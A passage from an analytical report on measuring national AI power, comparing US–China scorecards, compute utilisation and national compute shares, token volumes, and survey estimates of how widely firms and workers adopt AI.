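Publishing a strategy therefore counted almost four times as much as adopting the technology. Levy Yeyati warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing strategies and chasing patents, and this weighting gives them a reason to. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found that a first strategy changed little, so rewarding strategies this heavily is of little use to anyone interested in power. The 2025 edition moves in a better direction. According to a summary by Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, its six pillars include one for public-sector adoption and one for development and diffusion.

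### Scorecards of the US–China contest

Two 2026 studies compare the two sides part by part instead of ranking countries worldwide. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, divides the AI supply chain into eight layers. It uses market shares to score individual products from 0 to 4, then averages those scores into a score for each layer.

China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, and leads in energy. The other side dominates semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and leads slightly in connectivity. The two are level on AI models.

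The other side, however, is a bloc that Rhodium calls the "G7+", not the United States alone. It is made up of the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and equipment from Europe and Asia, so the semiconductor score measures the alliance's combined capability and would be a bad guide to what the US could do if it lost access to Taiwan.

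Rhodium's energy figures show why the layers need to be considered together. By 2030 China should have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres fitted with American hardware, more than double the projected US capacity. But Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so with Huawei's hardware that electricity would provide only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of American-equipped data centres. China also has to make or buy enough chips to use that power.

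The level score for models combines how capable a country's models are with how often they are downloaded. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But in 2025, models by Chinese developers made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, compared with 31% for American ones. Someone who believes the frontier theory would consider the capability gap and ignore the downloads.

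Download counts give Ding's followers only limited support, because a download doesn't show whether or where anyone used the model. Market share measures what a country supplies, but the gains from using AI can go to buyers in other countries. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, nearly halved its internal AI spending, partly by sending routine work to cheap Chinese models.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, published in May 2026, comes closer to covering the full path from capability to power. Its seven dimensions are policy, hardware, models and software, finance, energy, socioeconomics, and military and security. The bank treats the last two as sources of power and the others as enablers. The report uses no numerical weights because its authors place each side by judgement.

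The bank's scorecard gives the US a meaningful but narrow and fragile lead. The clearest US advantages are in hardware and finance. American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, compared with $98 billion for Chinese firms. China's greatest advantage is in energy. The two dimensions that matter most here are productivity and military power. The bank found no economy-wide productivity gains yet and no decisive shift in the military balance from AI, so the American lead on the scorecard is mostly in inputs.

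Judgement also has drawbacks, since nobody else can recompute the result or test how much it depends on one placement. But readers can at least see that the evidence on outcomes is thin, which a single score would hide.

### Ding's separate scores for innovation and diffusion

Ding (2024) prefers to score a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity to spread innovations separately rather than average them. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for the gap between the two when the capacity to spread innovations is lower.

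In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, Ding cites a comparison of several countries across nine areas of technology. The Soviet Union ranked as the most successful at pioneering innovations and the least successful at adopting them throughout its economy. Averaging the two rankings would have put it somewhere in the middle and hidden its weakness in adoption. Ding also cites a study in which measures of how information about new products and processes spreads tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patent rates did.

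Ding contrasts China's strong results on patents, papers and research spending with its weaker adoption of technology. China ranked 83rd and the US 16th on the International Telecommunication Union's index of access to and use of information technology. Chinese businesses were also slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. Ding treats high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions.

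Ding estimated how many universities could train ordinary AI engineers by counting those that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21, 159 American universities met this standard, compared with 29 Chinese ones.

The threshold is low, so the difference is striking, but this is an odd way to measure diffusion. It uses research papers, normally a sign of innovation, to estimate the supply of people who apply existing models. It also counts institutions rather than graduates, so a huge engineering school counts the same as a small college. A better measure would count the AI engineers that employers outside the technology industry hire each year.

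The university count also predates ChatGPT, and part of Ding's case is now out of date. Robot use is no longer evidence that China is slow to adopt technology. Rhodium reports that China is now the world's largest market for industrial robots and is about to pass Singapore for the most robots relative to population. It has about 1 billion 5G mobile subscribers, compared with roughly 700 million in the G7+ bloc.

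No Chinese seller of online business software earns more than $1 billion a year, while 37 American sellers do, with combined revenue of nearly $240 billion. This fits Ding's account only loosely, because the figures measure sellers' revenue rather than how many Chinese firms use software. Rhodium points out that Chinese firms could also use AI to write their own tools instead of paying for subscriptions.

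The claim that China is slow to adopt technology in general now looks too broad. It is still unclear whether China is slow to adopt AI outside manufacturing and consumer apps. Answering that requires current surveys of firms rather than rankings for older technologies. China's official target of 70% penetration of AI agents, devices and applications by 2027 doesn't help to answer it.

Ding (2023), in *Jeffrey Ding Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that assessments centred on innovation may rightly come first for some purposes, including assessing military power and control over supply chains. The diffusion deficit is mainly a forecast of long-run economic growth, so it is not suited to predicting the outcome of a war in 2028.

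### Components worth reusing

The totals are of little use for judging conversion, but some of the data behind them are good. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) comes with downloadable public data, so analysts can use the original figures instead of normalised scores. Figures in dollars or months can be compared from year to year, whereas a country's score out of 100 can fall simply because another country did better.

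For the frontier theory, the most useful component is the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models, supplemented by investment and computing capacity. For diffusion, better measures are AI skills across the workforce, hiring outside the technology industry, and robots per worker. Figures on active users help only if they record where the users are. Rhodium counts more than 1.4 billion monthly users of leading American AI products and about 1.3 billion of Chinese ones, but it sorts them by the developer's country, so a ChatGPT user in India counts toward the American total.

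Rankings can drop published strategies, mentions of AI in parliament and social media posts, because these take little effort to produce and a government can increase most of them without any office changing how it works. The indices and scorecards here are least useful for assessing the theory that stresses organisation. Only JPMorganChase's has a military dimension, and it doesn't count the units that have changed their staffing, rules or budgets.

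## Measuring how much computing power is put to use

Rankings that include computing power mostly count chips, supercomputers or data centres. These counts measure the *compute* (processing capacity for training and running AI models) a country would have if every chip ran all day at its advertised speed, which no chip does. *Compute utilisation* is the share of installed compute that is doing useful work. Productivity statisticians use "utilisation" differently, to mean how intensively firms use their staff and machines.

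### From chips bought to work done

AI chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with enough power and cooling. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, though by late 2025 it took weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even a short delay can leave a large share of chips idle when the stock triples in a year, as it did in 2025. By the end of that year, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Epoch AI calculates that the equivalent of about 16 million were running if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six. Between 20% and 40% of all the AI compute ever sold might therefore not have been in use yet.

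The owner then has to rent the working chips to a customer or assign them to a team. Some reserved chips sit idle between jobs, at night when fewer people use the team's product, or while engineers replace a failed part. A chip running a job also spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so it does fewer calculations per second than its maker advertises.

Multiplying the number of chips owned by the share that remains at each step gives the number of chips that would do the same work running constantly at full theoretical speed. In this example, which uses invented figures, Northland owns twice as many chips as Southland.

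| | Northland | Southland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips bought | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Share installed and powered | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Share of those rented or assigned | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Share of hours busy | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of theoretical speed reached within a job | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chip-equivalents at work | about 202,000 | about 203,000 |

Northland loses its lead even though none of its four shares looks terrible. The shares can be multiplied together only if each is a fraction of what the previous step left over. If a survey reports that 50% of all the chips a country has bought are busy, that figure already counts the chips still in boxes as idle, so multiplying it by the share installed would deduct them twice.

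### Speed within a job

The usual measure of the last step is *model FLOP utilisation*. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

model FLOP utilisation = operations per second that the model's mathematics requires ÷ the chips' theoretical maximum

Monitoring software may show a chip as 100% busy because a program is running on it, even when its model FLOP utilisation is 30%. Developers rarely reach 50% model FLOP utilisation. In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% for training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

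Outsiders can estimate the figure when a developer publishes enough detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips but about the same arithmetic speed, roughly 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Training takes about six operations for each token of text and each active parameter (a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model). V3 uses 37 billion parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

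required: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

available: 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The result is about 33%. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and the same run reaches only 17% of the 8-bit maximum. The gap comes from the choice of maximum, not the quality of the engineering, so anyone comparing two countries' figures has to check that both use the same number format.

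### National shares of AI compute

Analysts convert different chips to *H100-equivalents* by dividing each chip's theoretical speed, usually with 8-bit numbers, by the H100's. The AI estimates below all put the United States far ahead or China far behind, but they measure slightly different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters of AI chips, by location | About 75% | 15% |
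| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, traced through customs records and Chinese production | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own, wherever they are | 71% for these five companies | Not counted |
| Europe 2031 | Epoch AI's ownership data, measured by electrical power | Not given | About 11% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China plus chips that Chinese firms use abroad, as a share of the 20 million sold | Not given | About 14% |

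The first estimate comes from Epoch AI's list of individual clusters, the second from its *Geopolitics of AI* and the third from its data on chip owners, which Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chips model by model from company filings, press reports and simulations.

The first two estimates used different methods, so the drop in China's share from 15% to 10% is not evidence of a decline. A list of clusters depends on what outsiders can find, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the list's Chinese figures as a lower bound. In 2024, a Chinese state institute put China's share of total computing power at 26%, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), but that figure is little evidence of its share of AI chips.

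H100-equivalents also undercount some chips. Nvidia's H20, another chip made for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data). ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running finished models). China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each as one H100 would raise ChinaTalk's estimate for China from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. China is therefore probably less far behind in running models than in training them.

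Other adjustments lower the estimate of China's usable computing power. Chinese chips run on software that is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so they probably lose more of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's chips do.

### Idle capacity in China

China's industry ministry reported 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of June 2026, and a utilisation rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. The official series counts operations on 16-bit numbers (Tao, *China's AI compute centers*, 2025), so the total equals about 2.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million inside the country, mostly using data to the end of 2025. Chinese capacity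 has been growing fast, so the two figures are reasonably consistent.

The 71.4% figure is harder to use, because Xinhua doesn't define it and it covers all computing facilities, not only those for AI. It may be the share of equipment racks that hold machines. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, uses a local rack occupancy rate of about 76% to estimate how many chips the buildings hold. A rate like this would belong in the second row of the table for Northland and Southland, because it shows that machines are in place but not how many hours they run.

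Utilisation is far lower at some data centres in western China, where The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports rates as low as 20% to 30%, against an official target of at least 60%. Local governments built them with subsidies, partly to attract investment and please Beijing. Many had cheap power but too few fibre-optic cables, skilled staff and nearby customers. Inference for users on the east coast needs quick responses, so companies mostly kept it in the east.

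The Strategist doesn't explain how the 20% to 30% figure was measured, but a report from CAICT, a Chinese state institute, supports the general picture. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) states that workloads vary widely between AI computing centres and singles out those built by local governments or state-owned investors. CAICT is attached to the ministry that publishes the 71.4% figure, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

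Two other figures are more dramatic but deserve less trust. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeats a claim that up to 80% of new capacity was idle. That claim came from local Chinese publications via MIT Technology Review, and it was about the building boom of 2023 and 2024. The Star quotes a use rate below 5% for privately held servers, but that was for central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers.

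### Idle capacity in the United States

Good public figures for American utilisation are even scarcer. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that public sources rarely show how fully companies use their clusters, and the usual statistics don't show it either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a data centre can be any size and may have no AI chips.

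The best indirect evidence is the hourly price of renting a chip, which Epoch AI reported in May 2026 had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. The deal, which also covers part of a second site, costs up to $15 billion a year. Owners can't raise prices like this if many of their chips are idle, so the American losses probably occur mainly before chips are installed and while they are running jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

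So the two countries seem to waste compute at different steps. China has had powered buildings without enough customers, while customers in the United States have had to wait for powered buildings. Nobody has published figures good enough to compare them in a table like the one for Northland and Southland.

### Compute abroad and hidden compute

ChinaTalk thinks that more than a third of the compute available to Chinese firms is outside China.

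| How Chinese firms get the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

A companion article from ChinaTalk started from the computing that China's AI industry needs to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but the article's author admits to a good deal of guessing, and either method could easily have given a figure a million higher or lower.

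American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but renting the same chips over the internet is legal. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. During training, chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre rather than with users in China. This and Tan's examples weaken ChinaTalk's suggestion that the distance makes this compute unsuitable for large training runs.

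Cloud companies know who their customers are, or could find out, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that they don't share how much computing power they rent to Chinese firms, if they track it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One method started from indictments and press reports of chips that went missing outside China, then allowed for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of dealers inside China by their likely sales. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because investigators may have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of the missing chips. Trade statistics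 are another clue, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

A large data centre is harder to hide. At Horinger, Epoch AI used satellite images to tell which buildings had started operating, by checking whether the fans on their cooling towers were turning. It estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Satellites can show that a building is using power, but not what the chips are calculating or for whom. The Chinese government may know much more. Its industry ministry announced in 2026 that it now monitors computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

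### Who controls a data centre

A cluster in Malaysia might contain American-designed chips, belong to an American company and run full time for a Chinese one. It would count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. In discussing its own data, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a nation's AI power partly by its total computing speed, and its sovereignty by the share of that total it controls independently. China's share would be about 64% using ChinaTalk's figures, if everything inside the country is counted as under Chinese control. The share is useful, but total speed is a poor measure of power because it leaves out every loss described above.

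Whether to count rented compute depends on the question. An analyst forecasting how good Chinese models will be next year should include it, because a model trained in Malaysia can be copied to China as a file. Leaving it out is safer when judging what China could run during a war with the United States, because Washington or the host government could cut off access. Renting also exposes customers to possible monitoring. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' work but are technically able to, and that American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners from American providers.

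### What the chips are used for

A country could use all its chips efficiently for research and still see little or no effect on its power yet. Companies divide their compute between training new models, research (including the many experiments that never become products) and inference. Training and research build capability, so they matter most to the frontier theory. Inference runs the models that claims offices and supply depots use, so it matters more to Ding's theory.

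Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves other purposes. In mid-2025, for example, about half of Meta's chips ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on services such as Instagram. These systems earn taxable profits, but few people would call them a source of military strength. An analyst who wants to know what a country's compute contributes therefore needs figures for chip-hours by purpose, which companies seldom publish.

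### What national token volumes add

Tokens, the small units of text or other data that models read and write, give a rough measure of inference, and China's government publishes a national total. Zhu's *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* reports that average daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by mid-2025, 100 trillion by the end of that year and 140 trillion in March 2026. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion for June, which would mean use more than tripled in three months. But Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) was still quoting "more than 140 trillion" in August, so the June figure may have been counted differently.

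Growth on this scale is good evidence that people in China use AI far more than they did in 2024. It also allows a check on claims about idle chips. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter. If every token went through a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, 500 trillion a day would need:

2 × 37 billion × 500 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 430 EFLOPS

That is about a fifth of China's official capacity if the chips run at full theoretical speed, or half if they reach 40% of that speed. The real figure could be well above or below this, because models differ in size and providers often store text that a model has already processed, so that reusing it takes little computing power. But inference on this scale could plausibly use much of China's AI capacity.

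Tokens are a much worse measure of useful work, because AI agents reread their instructions and earlier steps as they go. An agent that takes 20 steps, adds 2,000 tokens at each and rereads everything so far will process 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens, of which only 40,000 are new. A badly designed agent that needs 40 steps for the same job will process 1.64 million. So a rise in token use, whether across China or inside the Pentagon, can come from less efficient software as well as from more work.

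Token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models, are also a limited guide to how countries compare. Xinhua reports that Chinese models processed more tokens there than American ones each week for 13 weeks running, up to late July 2026. Yang, in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, treats an earlier week of this kind as a significant moment in the spread of AI. But many large customers buy directly from the companies that make the models, so OpenRouter's figures leave them out. Like Rhodium's user counts, the figures also go by the country of the company that made the model, rather than the user's country.

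Many Chinese local governments now subsidise tokens by offering small businesses token vouchers or token loans, and Beijing is drawing up a grading system for "token factories", data centres that sell model output, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026). Vouchers may help firms find good uses for AI sooner, which would speed up diffusion. But they also pay for uses that firms wouldn't spend their own money on, so future growth in China's token count will be weaker evidence of value than past growth was. Spending by unsubsidised customers who renew their contracts would be better evidence.

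## Measuring how widely and deeply an economy uses AI

Token counts don't show how many firms or workers use AI, or what they use it for. Government statisticians and academics survey firms, workers and executives to find out, while AI companies study what their own customers do. The resulting rates differ widely. At the end of 2025, published US estimates were that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of workers had an employer that used it.

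### How one economy produces several adoption rates

Suppose an economy has 90 small firms with 10 workers each and 10 large firms with 500 workers each, and that 9 of the small firms (10%) and 6 of the large ones (60%) use AI.

share of firms: (9 + 6) ÷ 100 = 15%

share of workers employed by those firms: (9 × 10 + 6 × 500) ÷ 5,900 ≈ 52%

Statisticians call the second figure an *employment-weighted* rate because it weights each firm by its number of staff. It includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, even people who never use it themselves. If 40% of the staff at those 15 firms use AI, only about 21% of the economy's workers do.

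The real American economy is similarly lopsided. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. The employment-weighted rate is therefore the better guide to how much of national output AI could affect, while the rate by firm is more useful for Ding's question of whether AI has spread beyond large companies.

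### What American firms report

The Census Bureau runs the largest survey, with a sample of 1.2 million employers of all sizes outside farming. Every two weeks, the Bureau questions a different 200,000 of them. The question is whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. For the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the official series by the consultancy Kent Applied.

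Until November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. Allen's figures imply that the broader question raised the share of manufacturers reporting AI use from about 5% to 12% almost at once. If the old and new series are joined, they will show a surge in adoption that is mostly due to the change in the question.

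The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to rename AI. The bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The rate was 24.6% in the last round before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

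A bigger worry is that few firms reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10% when the bureau added questions about AI in the winter of 2025–26. That still produced about 117,000 responses, but a large sample would not remove the bias if AI users are more likely to respond. They may not be, since most of the regular questionnaire is about sales, staffing, prices and similar topics.

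### What workers and executives report

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, which reaches about 5,000 American adults online each quarter. The survey's main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", where generative AI means systems that create text, images, audio or video. The participants come from a paid online panel, so they may be unusually comfortable with software, but their answers about hours, earnings and working from home closely match government surveys. Gallup's separate panel gives a similar result. Brookings' *Counting AI* reports that nearly 26% of its respondents used AI daily or often during the week in late 2025, and another 19% used it at least sometimes during the year.

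Executives report much higher rates of AI use. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked them whether their firms used any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and "Other". Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked finance chiefs whether their companies had invested in AI and how much. McKinsey, a consultancy, reports the highest rate, but 36% of its respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

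| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Bureau | US employers of all sizes | Any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% of firms, November 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | About 5,000 US adults | Generative AI for one's own job | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Atlanta Fed | 1,032 US executives | Any of seven kinds of AI at the firm | 78%, employment-weighted, November 2025 |
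| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Active use at the firm | 69% of firms |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 finance executives | Money invested in AI | More than half of firms, 2025 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly nine in ten, mid-2026 |

Allen thinks the gap between the Census Bureau's survey and the other American surveys comes mainly from who they sample and whether they count firms or workers. The bureau's own data suggest that these differences explain only a small part of the gap with the Atlanta Fed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the Census rate for the same winter at 18% by firm and 32% when weighted by employment, so weighting accounts for 14 points of a 60-point gap. A shortage of large firms in the Census sample can't explain the rest, because even in October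 2026 only about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees told the bureau they used AI.

Most of the gap probably comes from what was asked and who answered. A manager whose factory has an ordinary robot arm will say yes to a list of seven technologies, but might never have thought of the arm as AI. Allen also suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report using AI because it is now a sign of efficiency.

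The Census figures may be too low. In the same winter survey, firms employing 41% of workers said their staff used AI for work tasks, and the worker survey found that 41% of workers used it. Both figures could be right only if nearly everybody at those firms used AI and nobody at the others did. More likely, many managers don't know that their staff use AI, or the worker survey's online panel overstates use.

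### Comparing Europe with the United States

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms with at least 10 employees whether they use any of seven AI technologies. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) lists the technologies, which include analysing or generating written language, recognising objects in images, automating workflows and moving machines. In 2025, 20% of these firms used at least one, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The share was 13.5% in 2024, and in 2025 it ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*.

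Some countries have since published results for 2026. The share of German firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland the share rose 17 points to 55%, and it was 83% among firms with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

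Official surveys put AI use at 37% of German firms and 25% of American ones, but these rates can't show which country is ahead. The German survey's cut-off at 10 employees doesn't explain the gap. American firms with 10 to 49 employees report rates of only 22% to 24%, and they would make up most of the sample if the Census Bureau dropped the smallest firms. The bureau's question may matter more, because it covers only the last two weeks and doesn't list technologies. When the Atlanta Fed read American executives a list, 69% of their firms counted as AI users, even without weighting by employment.

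Comparisons within Europe are much more reliable. *From Exposure to Adoption* compared firms' answers to Eurostat in 2024 with workers' reports of using generative AI. Across 31 countries the correlation was 0.87, although the two surveys asked about different technologies. In some industries many workers used AI while few firms said they did, which suggests that staff had started using it on their own.

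Even in Europe, a different survey can produce a rate twice as high. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports a Eurobarometer poll which found that 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management, but it describes the use as limited and experimental.

### What providers' records can see

Surveys of AI use depend on respondents' memory and honesty. AI providers' usage records don't rely on either, and they cover millions of real uses, but each provider has records only of its own customers.

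| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Which tasks people bring to Claude, and how much of the work they hand over | Users of other models, and China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use | What people ask for in a very large number of chats | Business accounts, and usually the user's occupation |
| Microsoft's AI diffusion reports | An estimate for each country of the share of people who use AI | What they use it for, and whether it is for work |
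| Ramp AI Index | Which US firms pay for AI each month | Free tools, and firms that aren't Ramp's customers |

Microsoft estimates AI use from data on its own products, adjusted for how common those products are in each country and how many people are online. This gives an estimate of the share of people who use AI, which chat records alone can't provide, but its accuracy depends on the adjustments.

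Ramp supplies company payment cards and spending software. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) wrongly presents what appears to be the same series as covering "all businesses". A firm that chooses modern spending software is probably more likely to buy AI than a typical plumber or corner shop.

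Chat records can show what work AI does, but the results differ between providers. Bick and colleagues compared how chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were spread across a standard US list of work tasks, and added their own worker survey as a fourth measure. The correlation between any two of the four measures was no higher than 0.4.

Part of the problem is that the software that sorts the chats has no data on users' occupations. If a lawyer drafting a legal document asks for a tighter paragraph, the chat looks like editing. The software classified more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the worker survey. An analyst who used the chat data to work out which industries AI is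 changing would badly overestimate the importance of editors.

Estimates of AI use also depend on which product is measured. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) separately analyses consumer chats with Claude, the traffic that businesses send to Anthropic's models through their own software, and Copilot use. A rise in any one of these could mean that a country is using more AI or that customers have switched from a competitor.

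### Five grades of depth

These adoption rates all count an insurer whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot to polish a letter the same as one that has rebuilt its claims office around a model. That difference in depth matters more for turning AI capability into power than a few percentage points of adoption. Depth of use can be divided into five grades, each with a sign that an observer could check.

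| Grade | What it looks like in a claims office | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried | A handler has asked a chatbot to draft a letter | Worker surveys; payments show only that the firm bought access |
| Weekly use | Most handlers use it every week | Worker surveys that ask about frequency; login records |
| Built into a process | Every new claim goes through the model before a handler opens it | Surveys by business function; business traffic in providers' records |
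| Process redesigned | New rules and rotas, with handlers moved to disputed claims | Survey questions on changes to workflow and training; company documents |
| Delegated to agents | An agent collects the documents, settles small claims and refers the rest | Providers' records of long tasks; audits of individual firms |

A firm can skip a grade, for instance by giving an agent a job that nobody did before. Its departments will often be at different grades.

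The evidence is thinner for measures further down the table. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs and 35% had used it in the previous week, so most who try it keep using it. Only 12% used it every day. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues were also light users, averaging 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

Use is also uneven among people who do the same work. Bick and colleagues showed each respondent the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but 70% in only one out of six. No task reached 70%. They call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

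In their data, experienced users also apply AI to more of their tasks, and people whose jobs include a task that suits AI well are more likely to use it for their other tasks. People seem to learn the tool for one purpose and then find others. If so, use should keep deepening even after the headline rate stops rising. Such learning would also fit Ding's emphasis on a broad base of skills.

Forecasts of which jobs AI could affect are a poor substitute for data on actual use. Different forecasts explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the forecasts imply, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills, while people with a lot of autonomy tend to use it more.

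The best source for the third grade is the Census Bureau's extra questions, which covered 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and customer service. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, while distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. A firm's report that it uses AI in marketing doesn't prove that the department depends on it. The switch-off test would show this, but it can't be done in a national survey.

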